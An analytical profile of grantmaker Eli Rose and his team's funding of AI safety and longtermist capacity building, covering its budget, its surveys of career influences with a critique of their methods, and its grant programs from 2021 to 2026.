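# Eli Rose on funding AI safety and longtermist capacity building

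## Who Eli Rose is and what capacity building means

Eli Rose is a grantmaker who leads the Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025. His team funds courses, fellowships, conferences, student groups and media that bring people into work on the dangers of advanced AI and, to a lesser degree, engineered pandemics. Funders use the terms "capacity building" and "field-building" for work that increases the number, skill and connections of the people tackling a problem. Direct work, by contrast, is research, policy or anything else aimed at the problem itself.

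Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could severely or even irreversibly harm humans worldwide, such as a pandemic that wrecks the world economy. Rose's team has recruited heavily from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find and take the actions that help others most. Many of them became concerned about these risks through longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

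### Career

According to his staff profile, Coefficient Giving's *Eli Rose*, Rose studied computer science and creative writing at Oberlin College and was director of engineering at Mentor Collective, an educational technology company, before he joined Open Philanthropy in 2020. He was a program associate in early 2022 and a senior program associate in 2023. Open Philanthropy listed him as a program officer in 2025, and he is now program director. Claire Zabel, who led the team before him, has moved to a separate group at the funder that plans for the possibility of transformative AI (AI that changes civilization at least as much as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution did) within a few years. A deputy director oversees both Rose's work and technical AI safety grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *George Rosenfeld*.

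He has held one notable position outside the funder. In April 2023, *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* (Robinson, Ross and Beckstead, 2023) announced that the board had elected him a trustee. Effective Ventures was a pair of charities, one American and one British, that provided a legal home for several effective altruist projects. 80,000 Hours' *Announcing our plan to become an independent organisation* confirms that these included the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports EA groups and runs conferences. CEA was also a grantee of Rose's employer, Open Philanthropy, which recommended $2,360,192 to the American charity for CEA's use two months after his election. Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism* (2023) places the grant in the focus area of Rose's own team.

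Michael Plant, commenting on the board announcement, pointed out that all four American trustees were current or former Open Philanthropy staff and called the arrangement a "conflict of interest nightmare". Another commenter thought it reasonable for an undersized board to add two people quickly during a crisis and recruit more widely later. Plant's factual point is correct. Rose was a trustee of a charity that received money from the program he worked on, though that does not establish that he was involved in the grant.

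In February 2024 Rose moved to the British board, where Zabel was giving up her seat (Gledhill, 2024, *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*). The Charity Commission's *Trustees EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION* dates the appointment to 9 February. The group had already decided to break up. In December 2023, Effective Ventures' *EV updates* announced that CEA and the other projects would become independent, but CEA was still part of the group when it published its report on 2025, *Building sustainable momentum*.

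### The team and its money

The team has changed its name more than once. In 2022 it was the Longtermist EA Movement-Building team, and Zabel (2022), in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team*, described its aim as enlarging and supporting the pool of people well placed to work on longtermist projects. It then became Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism), and by October 2023 it had its present name. In *AMA*, a public question session that month, Cotra, Hazell and colleagues (2023) said the funder had dropped "longtermism" across its risk teams because people don't need to hold that philosophical position to work on AI or biological risks. Ajeya Cotra, who then led the technical AI safety grants, added that the new name implied no specific change of strategy.

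Rose's team kept funding the effective altruism movement after the team's name changed, and he has described CEA as an example of the effective altruist infrastructure it funds. In a forum comment about how to measure spending on AI safety, he also argued that between half and all of the money spent on longtermist community-building should count toward the total. He picked 75 percent "at a whim", but the comment makes clear that he regarded much of the community work as AI safety work.

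His colleague Asya Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, says the team is now mostly focused on AI. She says it has 11 staff, who make up a third of the funder's AI grantmaking capacity, and that it gave away over $150 million in 2025. The recipients include MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors; BlueDot Impact, which runs courses; Constellation, a research center in Berkeley; and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. In 2021 the team gave away about $60 million, and in early 2022 it had four members. Grants and staff have therefore grown at about the same rate, with giving per head staying at roughly $14 million or $15 million a year.

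The team evaluates its grantees largely when they apply for renewed funding. In the 2023 session, Rose said that it reviews a program's track record at that point and builds its view of the whole area from those reviews. He has also corrected outsiders' guesses about the team's reasons. When a forum user suggested that protest activity by the leaders of AI Safety Camp, a training program, had made the program politically impossible to fund, Rose replied that the protests had played no part in the decision to reject it.

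### The multiplier argument

Bergal's case for spending money on recruiting and training instead of direct work starts from what is often called the multiplier effect. A person can spend a little time on direct work, or use that time to bring an equally talented friend into the field for the rest of the friend's career. She argues that recruiting the friend usually does more good because it adds almost a whole extra career.

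Suppose two equally able friends each have 40 working years ahead of them, and each year of direct work by either of them counts as one unit.

- If the first friend does direct work throughout and the second stays in another field, the total is 40.
- If the first spends one year drawing the second in, both then have 39 years left, and the total is 78.

That is 1.95 times as much, in line with Bergal's "almost a factor of 2". Even a small chance of success is enough. If the attempt works with probability p, the expected total is 39 + 39p, which exceeds 40 when p is above 1/39, or about 2.6 percent.

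Bergal calls this the naive case and says it depends on two premises. One concerns how much the direct work given up is worth. Suppose the first friend is three times as productive as the second. Staying with direct work now yields 120 units, and a successful year of recruiting yields 117 + 39 = 156. The gain shrinks to 1.3 times, and the attempt needs about a one in 13 chance of success to break even. For a truly exceptional researcher, recruiting could be worse than direct work.

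Bergal says she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work, but she thinks many of the marginal hires at AI safety organizations could found or help start capacity-building groups, and would have more impact if they did. When she put this to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety lab Redwood Research, he said he did not know how many of them had the ability, but that those who did should strongly consider it. When Bergal arrived in 2021, she split her time between technical grants and capacity building. She then moved to capacity building full-time because she thought that team was several times more impactful. She adds that technical opportunities look significantly better now than they did then.

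The other premise is that deliberate effort can change what able people do with their careers. Bergal relies on surveys of people in the field, many of whom credited programs the team had funded, but it is hard to know what they would have done otherwise. Catherine Brewer, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that her friends at Oxford had perhaps led her to take AI safety seriously six months sooner. In the example above, a year of recruiting that adds only six months of work is a loss. Brewer added that the early start led her to a summer fellowship, so six months may understate the effect, but the argument depends mostly on whether the effect is closer to half a year or 39 years.

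A recruit may also do harm. Bergal grants that capacity building can misrepresent ideas to broad audiences, put off people who might have been sympathetic, or empower people who make the field worse, and she names Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a substantial negative. Her best guess is that the good has outweighed the bad. Commenters on her post worried more specifically that training programs supply staff to the companies building more powerful AI. One defender of MATS replied with invented figures. If 10,000 researchers are advancing AI and 1,000 are working on safety, a program that adds 500 to each side improves the ratio from ten to one to seven to one. But if the danger lies in how fast AI advances, the extra 500 researchers advancing it add to the danger even though the ratio improves. The defender's better evidence was a survey of MATS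 alumni in which 1.4 percent were working on capabilities and 49 percent were working or interning on alignment or control.

### Short timelines

The example assumed 40 useful years. Many people in the field expect far fewer. One commenter on Bergal's post guessed that half of the people who start working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. The commenter wrote that if so, funders should already be giving less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment.

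Bergal answered a different question about timelines, whether short ones favor direct work over capacity building. She accepted that short timelines weaken the case for programs aimed at high-school students. But she said that many other people, including some university students, start doing useful work less than a year after first getting involved, so most capacity building still looks very good.

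That one year of preparation matters a great deal if the horizon in the example drops from 40 years to four. Direct work throughout then yields 4 units. A year of successful recruiting, followed by a year in which the recruit prepares, yields 3 + 2 = 5, so the attempt is worth making only if it has a better than even chance of success. If preparation takes three years, the recruit contributes nothing in time and the total falls to 3. Bergal's reply therefore addresses the right question, though she bases it on cases she has seen and not on a measured average.

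It does not fully answer the first commenter's point that newcomers would be outclassed however soon they started. Another commenter argued that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes through their research, and that more comes from helping others understand the stakes. The first commenter conceded that the point about being outclassed applies much less to policy and communications. That seems right, and it would favor recruits who can contribute soon and in roles other than research.

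### Who makes the grants

Recruiting is also a problem within the team. Zabel and Rose wrote in *Open Phil's longtermist EA movement-building team is hiring* (February 2022) that longtermism had more money available than people able to use it well. They wanted colleagues who knew effective altruism and longtermism deeply, could write honestly about sensitive subjects, would take on whatever work was most useful, and enjoyed arguing about the merits of projects. They gave more weight to work tests and interviews than to credentials, and offered $5,000 for any referral that led to a hire.

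By October 2023 the funder was hiring for more than 20 positions across its risk teams, and a member of the public asked why any one hire would matter when so many applicants must be about equally good. Rose disagreed that they were. He said that in earlier rounds, it had often seemed that his team would have hired nobody if the top one to three candidates had been unavailable, and he had seen rounds end without a hire. His "unconfident best-guess" was that the hiring bar had been somewhat too high, and he suggested this was because teams unsure of their strategy look for people with an unusually wide range of skills.

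He also said the team probably weighed past experience less than many employers do. For a role working with university groups, he wanted someone who had run one, and he thought extroversion and proactive communication mattered more there than in other roles.

In 2026 the funder described much the same shortage on a larger scale. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* named people, not funding, as the biggest constraint, and said that each grantmaker was responsible for more than $10 million a year on average. Since 2022, familiarity with the field of catastrophic risk had replaced deep familiarity with effective altruism on the list of desired traits, and ambition and speed had been added. Rose's team still preferred generalists, partly because it often helped other teams with their grants. In May Coefficient Giving advertised for ten or more people across five teams,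 including his.

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world work full-time as AI safety grantmakers. He had spent two and a half years on the funder's AI governance team, but called the figure a low-confidence guess that took him 20 minutes. He explained that much of the work consists of finding founders, designing programs and advising grantees, as well as judging unsolicited proposals. He had regularly seen plausible proposals turned down or left waiting because nobody had time to assess them.

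The blogger Scott Alexander questioned the argument of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* in a May 2026 comment. He recalled asking Hazell, about an earlier post on the same theme, why charities didn't hire some of the many bright young people who want such work. Hazell had answered that the job called for relatively senior people. Alexander wrote that, if so, the funder should say this when it advertises. He also doubted that money had to go unspent, since he could name five organizations able to absorb another $10 million. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that generalist roles often suit new graduates, but that a team can take on only so many before it needs experienced managers. He added that some of the organizations might be waiting for review.

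Part of the delay did come from the funder's own procedures. Later in 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported that the organization had shortened its investigations and that a typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and field-building that year, up from $351 million in 2025, and still named staff time as the main limit.

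## The 2020 survey of what led people into longtermist work

Bergal's case for capacity building rests partly on two surveys by the team. Rose, who had recently joined, ran the first with Zabel between September and November 2020 and published the results in seven forum posts in August and September 2021. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the team wanted to learn which community-building efforts had drawn people into longtermist work or made them more useful there, so that it could make better grants.

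### Who answered

Only people Rose and Zabel invited could take part. They asked advisers in technical AI safety, biosecurity, community-building and several other fields to suggest people who did longtermist work, or might, and whose careers looked especially valuable. If someone could bar a candidate from the field for good, the adviser should be willing to give up a one-time donation of $150,000 to their second-favorite organization to prevent it. Zabel then adjusted the list, using her own judgment and further opinions. Of the 242 people invited, 217 answered, or about 90 percent, which is a high rate for a form that took perhaps three hours, though each respondent received $200.

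Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, reports that 61 percent of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities and 68 percent had studied science, engineering or another technical subject. They were also much more involved in effective altruism than the people who answered the movement's own open survey that year. Rose and Zabel had looked for people who either knew the movement's ideas well or had a close tie to someone in the community, so respondents were likely to give the movement a good deal of credit. Someone who came to AI safety through an ordinary machine learning career and was unknown to the advisers was unlikely to be invited.

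The choice of respondents also limited the period the answers cover. Rose and Zabel wanted to study recent influences, so they asked for people whose promise had become clear since mid-2017. But advisers usually noticed people two to four years after they first encountered the ideas. The median respondent had first heard of the ideas in 2015, and Rose thinks most of the influences in the survey date from 2015 to 2018. A program that did its best work before or after those years looks weaker in the results than it was.

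### How the answers became scores

Rose calculated four measures of how much each influence had helped. He first asked respondents open questions about what had made their expected good effect on the world greater than that of siblings or classmates with similar abilities and backgrounds. Respondents then picked the four most important factors. One measure is an influence's share of all 867 factors picked. Another is the share of respondents who mentioned the influence anywhere in their answers to the open questions.

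The other two measures come from a later part of the form, where respondents rated how much each of 34 organizations, writings and meeting places connected with effective altruism or neighboring communities had helped or hindered them. "Slightly helped" earned 1 point, "helped" earned 3 and "helped a lot" earned 10, with matching negative scores for hindrance. Respondents could use the top rating at most three times. Rose called the result "impact points". Finally, respondents chose the three items that had helped them most, and Rose calculated each item's share of those choices.

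Each measure also has a weighted version. Advisers gave every respondent a number for the likely altruistic value of their career, so that one person with a weight of 40 counts as much as two with a weight of 20. If respondent i has weight wᵢ and gives item j a score of rᵢⱼ, the item's weighted share of impact points is

Σᵢ wᵢrᵢⱼ ÷ Σₖ Σᵢ wᵢrᵢₖ

where the bottom line adds up the scores of all items k. An imaginary respondent with a weight of 20 might answer as follows. (LessWrong is a web forum about reasoning and AI, and Peter Singer is a moral philosopher.)

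| Item | Rating | Points | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group | Helped a lot | 10 | 200 |
| 80,000 Hours | Helped | 3 | 60 |
| LessWrong | Helped, but also slightly hindered | (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1 | 20 |
| Peter Singer's works | Slightly helped | 1 | 20 |
| Total | | 15 | 300 |

The university group gets 10 of this person's 15 points, or 67 percent. Suppose her top four factors in the open questions were the group, coaching from 80,000 Hours, her mother and a naturally open mind. The group is one factor in four, so it gets 25 percent. Rose generally split credit for coaching between 80,000 Hours and the coach, who would get 12.5 percent each. The group's share falls by more than half, even though her opinion of it hasn't changed, because it now splits the credit with influences such as her mother.

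The weights make a large difference to a few items. Most respondents had weights below 100, but a handful had much higher ones. A person with a weight of 100 who says an organization helped a lot gives it 1,000 weighted points, as many as five such people with weights of 20. OpenAI scored far better on the weighted measures than on the unweighted ones because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased their impact. (They answered before the departures that led to the founding of Anthropic.)

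Rose acknowledged that the weights involved a lot of guesswork. People who had been in the field longer tended to get higher weights, partly because they had had more time to do impressive things. When he left out the roughly 30 percent of respondents with the lowest weights, the main results changed little. He preferred the weighted versions. He couldn't say which of the four measures was best, so he recommended relying on them about equally.

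### What respondents credited

Before the survey, Rose and Zabel thought it plausible that a few community-building efforts had done over 100 times as much for these people as the rest. If that were true, a funder should find those few and largely ignore the others. In the survey, the highest-scoring item received about 40 times as many impact points as the lowest, and no item received more than 10 percent of the total. Rose concluded that the distribution was substantially flatter than they had thought possible, though the differences were still large.

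The scoring explains some of that flatness. A program that changed the course of someone's career can earn at most ten times as many points from that person as an article that helped slightly. The measures that count people's top choices don't fix this, because they weight every choice equally. Rose also didn't adjust for the size or cost of each effort, so the figures don't show which one achieved the most per dollar.

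Across the measures, organizations accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the impact respondents reported from the 34 items, books, blogs and other content for 20 to 30 percent, and groups and discussion platforms for 10 to 20 percent. When direct contact with particular people is also counted, the shares are roughly 40 percent for organizations, 30 percent for individuals, 15 percent for content, and 10 percent for groups and platforms. Only the top-factor measure allows this comparison, and it covers only the 38 percent or so of factors that Rose could match to a named person or an item on the list. The organizations' 40 percent is therefore about 15 percent of all the factors respondents picked. Many of the unmatched factors were things like a supportive family or broad answers such as "EA community". Rose estimated that 45 to 50 percent of all the factors had a clear connection to effective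 altruism or neighboring communities.

The items that did well on most measures were 80,000 Hours, CEA, local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute (a research center at Oxford), and the writings of Singer, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rose noted that some individuals' writing had apparently done as much for respondents as whole organizations had. He also found that items linked to the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong and tries to improve human reasoning, drew negative reactions more often than other items, though some still scored well overall.

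Among the groups, those at universities received 65 to 75 percent of all impact points. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40 to 55 percent, while those at the other 11 universities in the top 15 received about 10 percent in total. Rose thought this suggested there might be room to do much more at places like Princeton and MIT, but cautioned that some groups had started more recently than others.

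The respondents' educational backgrounds complicate that suggestion. Rose found that 7 percent had been undergraduates at MIT, against 8 percent each at Oxford and Cambridge, which have more than twice as many undergraduates. An MIT student was therefore about twice as likely to end up in the survey as one at Oxford or Cambridge. A stronger group at MIT might have brought in even more people, or students there might have been finding their way into the field without one, in which case a new group would add less than the Oxford group's record suggests. The survey doesn't show which is true. A fair number of respondents had also founded or organized the groups they credited, so it is hard to separate the effect of being a member from the effect of running the group.

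Respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at a median age of 20. When Rose and Zabel asked what age would have been best, the average answer was 16. Many wished they had known before they decided what to study. These averages are approximate because Rose had to turn written answers into numbers. He entered "in high school" as 16 and "the earlier the better" as 12. Three people said they should have heard the ideas at age zero.

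Rose considered that respondents might remember their younger selves as more receptive than they were, but still thought the answers meaningfully strengthened the case for high school outreach. A funder would be unwise to rely on them heavily, because everyone who answered had ended up accepting the ideas, and a teenager who heard them at 16 and was permanently put off would not have been invited to take the survey.

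### The 2023 survey

The team ran a similar survey in 2023, with 329 respondents, and Bergal published some of the results three years later in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Again, respondents named the four most important influences on their careers without seeing a list. Sixty percent named at least one program or organization that the team was funding. A university group appeared in 25 percent of the answers, 80,000 Hours in 20 percent, EA Global conferences and their regional versions in 12 percent, and Yudkowsky's writing in 11 percent.

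These figures are not directly comparable with the much lower ones from 2020, when no item earned over 10 percent of the impact points. The 2023 figures are percentages of people, each of whom could name four influences, while most of the 2020 figures are shares of a fixed total of credit. If all 329 people named four influences, they named 1,316 in total. The 82 who named university groups are 25 percent of the people, but their mentions would be only 6 percent of the total. Likewise, 60 percent of people named something the team funded, and their mentions of such programs could make up anywhere from 15 percent of all mentions, if each named one, to 60 percent, if each named four.

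The two surveys also use different categories. CEA appears in only 2 percent of the 2023 answers, but that survey lists its conferences separately. In 2020, the conferences earned most of CEA's points, so the two surveys together don't show that CEA's influence declined.

Who is surveyed can matter even more than how the answers are counted. 80,000 Hours surveyed its own users in 2022, and 61 percent called it the most influential resource for their careers. It had advertised the survey in its newsletter, on its podcast and on its website, and had written to people it believed it had helped. A year later, only 20 percent of the team's respondents put 80,000 Hours among their top four.

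Bergal acknowledges a milder version of the same problem in the team's survey, which found some of its respondents through organizations that do capacity building. As a hypothetical example, if 100 of the 329 respondents came from organizations the team funded, and all 100 named such an organization, the figure for everyone else would be about 42 percent instead of 60. That would still be impressive, and the team says it tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data.

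### How far to trust the answers

People often misjudge what a program did for them. In *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox compared participants' opinions of an American job-training program with estimates of its effect from a randomized experiment. The opinions were unrelated to the measured effects, but they were related to how much service people had received, how well they were doing afterward and how much their situation had improved. Job training is very different from AI safety, and someone may remember a decisive conversation better than they can estimate the value of a course. Still, Rose and Zabel chose people whose careers were going well, and participants in the job-training study who were doing well tended to give the program credit it might not deserve.

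Rose found signs that some of the survey answers were unreliable. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second among the 34 items when respondents worked from the list, but 13th or 15th on the open questions. It employed Rose and Zabel, ran the survey and knew who had written each answer, and respondents may also have been crediting it for other programs it funded, so Rose advised readers to mostly ignore its ranking. Local and university groups ranked fourth or seventh with the list and first or joint first without it. When Rose examined the answers of 50 respondents, he found that about 20 percent had named one item as a top factor and then passed it over for a different one once they saw the list. He suspected that some people who were asked whether an organization had helped them were answering whether they liked it.

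The open questions deserve more trust for that reason, and the answers to them support the finding that groups mattered. But they don't remove the funder's influence entirely, because respondents knew who was asking and some may have hoped for a grant one day. Some of the advisers who chose the respondents also worked at organizations on the list.

A more basic problem is that both surveys collected success stories. Rose wrote that his survey captured very little about people who had started toward longtermist work and turned away, or who might have started under other conditions. A group that inspired five members and alienated 50 could look excellent. The surveys also lack a comparison group of similar people who never encountered these programs. Tracking applicants who narrowly got into a fellowship and those who narrowly missed would give a much better idea of what the fellowship changed.

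Without such a comparison, dividing up credit is weak evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Bergal interviewed Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for her post, though she says she cherry-picked her interviews to some extent. He had expected to go into finance. He described a summer program, the effective altruism group at Cambridge, a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships, after which he took a job at Anthropic. If he needed both the group and the call, removing either would have lost the field his whole career, and each could be given full credit for it. If either alone would have been enough, removing one would have made no difference. A survey that gives each of them a share of the credit yields the same numbers in both cases. Rose and Zabel did ask whether something else would have had a similar effect, but none of the four measures uses the answers.

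Rose also worried about the small number of respondents and did no significance testing. A commenter replied that the survey had more statistical power than he might expect, since 200 people rating ten things each would produce 2,000 ratings, and an analyst can adjust for people who rate everything generously. The commenter also said the survey had apparently reached a large part of a small population. Both are fair reasons to put more trust in comparisons among the 34 items. They help much less with individual groups, because only 155 respondents had dealt with any group, and those respondents mentioned 66 different ones. Collecting more ratings also wouldn't correct a bias that all the respondents share.

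Age now seriously limits both surveys. Bergal says the 2023 answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, and that people who joined before 2023 were more likely to arrive through effective altruism, whereas newcomers now often encounter AI safety directly. Only six of the 329 respondents named MATS, which has since become one of the team's biggest grantees. MATS was new at the time, so the low number isn't evidence against it, but it does mean the surveys offer little direct support for some of the team's largest current grants.

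Rose published only the ten best scores on each measure, so outsiders can check only part of the work. He withheld the rest because he feared that readers would think worse of low-scoring organizations than the evidence justified, but he offered to discuss sharing more with people who could use it. He described the results as one of many kinds of evidence informing the team's view of what works, and he announced no change in grantmaking policy with them. He considered it worth knowing if just five of these respondents said that something had meaningfully affected them.

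## Calls for proposals and grants to individuals, 2021 to 2026

In July 2021, before Rose published the results of the team's 2020 survey, Bergal and Zabel cited its findings in a call for proposals, a public invitation to apply for particular kinds of grants. Open Philanthropy would consider funding programs for promising young people and projects that brought podcasts, videos, books and other material about longtermism and related ideas to large audiences. Bergal and Zabel hoped that effective altruism and longtermism could become "routine parts of conversation in intellectual spaces".

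### The 2021 outreach call

They were looking for camps, scholarships, workshops and similar programs for people aged 15 to 25 who were unusually gifted in subjects such as science, economics, philosophy or debate. They thought the best programs would introduce participants to people already working to improve the long-term future, and that some might eventually reach tens of thousands of people a year. To give applicants ideas, they made up examples in which AI safety was one of several subjects. These included a free two-week summer school in Oxford, a week in Berkeley combined with a $20,000 scholarship, a monthly AI safety workshop for computer science undergraduates, and talks about careers in preventing biological catastrophes.

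Much of the argument for reaching people young came from the survey. Respondents wished they had heard of effective altruism at about 16, and Bergal and Zabel pointed out that about a quarter had first encountered it or related ideas by 18, even though few outreach projects focused on people that young. But when the survey team asked how to interest similar people in these ideas, only 10 percent of responses mentioned starting younger.

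Bergal and Zabel also acknowledged that some high school outreach projects had reported less success. They thought those projects were not targeted enough to show much about programs for carefully selected students. That may be right, but without those projects, their evidence came largely from people for whom early contact had worked.

They called work with young people a sensitive area because a program could put participants in environments where they had bad experiences. They referred applicants to CEA's community health team for advice.

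### Rose's 2022 update

Rose (2022) reported in *Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects* that Open Philanthropy had given out more than $5 million in the call's first year. He counted 93 applications in his introduction and 94 in his statistics. About 24 of the 94 seemed unrelated to effective altruism or longtermism, which left 70.

| Outcome | Applications | Share of the 70 |
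|---|---|---|
| Funded | 25 | 36% |
| Rejected | 28 | 40% |
| Referred to other funds | 15 | 21% |
| Still under review | 1 | 1% |
| Withdrawn | 1 | 1% |

The team therefore funded 27 percent of all the applications it received and 36 percent of the relevant ones. Excluding the 15 referrals raises the second figure to 45 percent. Also excluding the pending and withdrawn applications raises it to 47 percent (25 of 53), which best reflects how the team judged the proposals it decided on itself.

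An applicant's chance of getting money from any funder was between about 36 percent, if the other funds rejected all 15 referred projects, and about 57 percent, if they accepted all 15. Rose didn't say how those projects fared.

The 25 grants averaged over $200,000, although a few large ones may account for much of the total. They were a small part of the team's giving, which had been about $60 million in 2021.

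One grant went to *Asterisk*, a new quarterly magazine of ideas from in and around effective altruism, run by Clara Collier. Another paid for the Apollo Fellowship, a summer program that introduced young competitive debaters to subjects such as AI, longtermism and utilitarianism. The Eon Essay Contest offered students scholarship money for essays on *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about threats to humanity's future. Rose picked his examples to show variety, so they may not be typical of the 25.

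People who were unsure whether to start a project could ask for a planning grant, which paid for up to three months of testing and revising an idea without any commitment to carry it out. The first application was only a short form with a project description of under 750 words. Rose also offered 15-minute video calls to anyone with questions. When a commenter asked about outreach to mid-career technology workers, Rose said he could think of projects in that area that sounded good, but that he could tell little from the audience alone about whether to fund one.

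Rose did this because he believed that the number and quality of applications limited the program more than available funding did, and he expected this to remain true for the foreseeable future. The team had rejected 28 relevant proposals while it still had money to spend, so another strong applicant would have led to another grant, but a larger budget wouldn't have unless the team lowered its standards. However, how scarce good proposals seem depends on how demanding the funder is. Rose didn't publish the reasons for the rejections, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 28 were plainly weak and how many a less selective funder would have supported.

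He still listed in-person programs for young people first among the projects he wanted to see. The rest of the list was, in order, efforts to draw suitable people into AI safety research, work on other longtermist causes, media and advertising, training in reasoning, and outreach beyond the English-speaking West.

### Translation grants

Six days later, Rose and Waldmann (2022) announced a program for the last of these in *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content*. Rose argued that a translator can be thought of as a miniature copy of the author. Someone who translates a successful essay into French achieves some fraction of the original's effect without having to be a first-rate writer. Translators can also use hindsight to choose the one piece in ten, or in 100, that turned out best.

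Rose pointed out that this picture omits the need to get translations to readers, who may find it hard to get jobs or attend events in the field if they don't speak English. On the other hand, those readers are less likely to come across the same ideas elsewhere, so a translation may make more difference to each of them.

Applicants had to be fluent in a language other than English, and the team was open to most languages with over five million speakers. Applicants could translate material themselves or supervise professionals, and Rose recommended supervising to those willing to do it. The team paid by the hour, based on its estimate of market rates for good freelancers. The minimum was five hours of work a week at first and rose to 20 in March 2023.

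One of several readers who had doubts said the team should recruit trained translators, because speaking two languages doesn't make someone good at translating. Rose replied that a bilingual person can often recognize a bad translation without being able to produce a better one, and that recognizing quality matters more for a supervisor. He also cited a pilot in which an intern, judging blind, found no notable difference between the best Portuguese translations by professionals and the best by bilingual effective altruists. He granted that the pilot was weak evidence because it was small and had only one judge.

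A commenter who was translating similar material into Russian had found that most people don't notice serious mistakes in a text that reads well. If that is generally true, it is a problem for Rose's model, because supervisors may lack the skill he expected them to have.

Another reader suggested that the team delay funding for some randomly chosen languages and compare the results. Rose thought the drawbacks of delay were too great, and that a handful of languages, each with its own complications, would yield little information. He expected to learn more from following the grants. With so few languages, a randomized comparison might well have missed any effect that wasn't large. But following the grants could more easily show who read a translation than what those readers would have done without it.

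In November 2023, Waldmann announced the end of the individual grants. The team had made around 40, worth about $950,000 in total, and lacked the staff time to continue. The average grant was about $24,000, at most about an eighth of the average under the outreach call, but each still had to be assessed. The team now wanted people who would work full-time, hire translators and check their output, and it directed them to its general application form. By April 2025, total support for translation had reached about $1,766,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Funding for effective altruism related translation projects*. Recipients included organizations in France, Germany, Japan, Norway and Vietnam.

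### Careers, courses and the Century Fellowship

The team also ran three programs that Rose did not announce in his own posts, only one of which is still open. Rose is now program director on the fund that Coefficient Giving uses for career support, among other things.

| Program | Who could apply | What it offered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career development and transition funding | People at any career stage, in any country | Money for degrees, unpaid internships, independent study or a period of career change | Open |
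| Course development grants | Academics in any country | Roughly $30,000 to $50,000 for a mid-career academic to develop a university course | Closed for the foreseeable future |
| Century Fellowship | Mainly people early in their careers, in any country | At least $100,000 a year for two years, plus other benefits | Closed since September 2023 |

Career funding began as a program for people early in their careers, and the team later widened it. Two rounds of early-career awards came to about $1.8 million and $4.9 million, each spread over two years. Applicants for Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* submit a proposal and a personal statement of no more than 250 words each, and the funder favors people who want to work on AI or biological risks. It may turn down a promising applicant who has equivalent support from elsewhere, because it aims to fund people who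 would otherwise lack the money. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving began several weeks of joint application review with BlueDot Impact, while keeping the final decision.

Alexandra Souly used a grant to leave a software job at Microsoft and take a master's degree in machine learning. She later joined the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a biology software company, received a grant that covered his living expenses for a few months. He now works on tests of whether AI could help someone misuse biology, and estimates that without the grant his career change would have taken several months longer.

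The funder chose to publicize these successes, and even so, Cai estimates only that the funding saved months, not that it made the career possible. Hazell similarly says in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but that his career grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner. Speeding up someone's career, as with Brewer's six months, is worth far less than bringing in someone who would never have entered the field. It can still be a good use of money if it is cheap, or if the next few years matter much more than later ones.

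The course grants paid for summer salaries, time off from other teaching, and assistants. Eligible subjects included AI alignment, biological risks, effective altruism, and the philosophical case for and against longtermism, and the team welcomed critical approaches. One grant gave the University of Illinois $58,141 from Open Philanthropy for a course by Ben Levinstein on computation and humanity's future. The team hoped professors would teach each course at least three times, which would spread the cost over more students, but didn't require it.

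The Century Fellowship was much more generous and less restrictive. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Century Fellowship*, fellows also received $10,000 a year for personal development and could get seed funding for a new organization with up to five full-time collaborators. The team gave more weight to the applicant than to the plan, which it expected to change. Fellows who lost interest in the program's goals could leave at any time and receive three more months of pay. Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship 2022 Cohort* put the cost of the 2022 cohort at $1,889,027 over two years.

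The team closed the fellowship because it came to think shorter grants, or grants for specific activities, made more sense in almost all cases. It said recent changes in the funding landscape were not the main reason. It continued to fund individuals, but no longer through a program that promised two years of support for whatever they thought best.

### The 2024 calls

In August 2024, Rose and Bergal replaced the 2021 call with two new ones. The first, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, was for projects that would bring people into the field, support those already there, or contribute to discussion of what transformative AI might do, good or bad. It listed courses, fellowships, conferences, local groups, books and documentaries, among other things. Rose and Bergal suggested that information security and the governance of computing power might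 be more neglected than technical alignment research, because the team had already funded several training programs in the latter.

They gave made-up examples quite different from those of 2021: a retreat for law students, a conference for economists, a workshop on testing the capabilities of language models, and a meeting between researchers in AI safety and AI ethics, fields with differing views of the dangers. They excluded most direct work. For instance, an academic lab was unlikely to get general funding for its research, though it might get money for a training program it hosted.

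The second call was for programs and events on other subjects, such as effective altruism, biosecurity and forecasting. Open Philanthropy's examples were Condor Camp, a summer program for Brazilian students interested in existential risk, and the EA Global conferences. Applicants with AI projects were supposed to use the first call, but Rose and Bergal said the choice of call was unlikely to affect the outcome.

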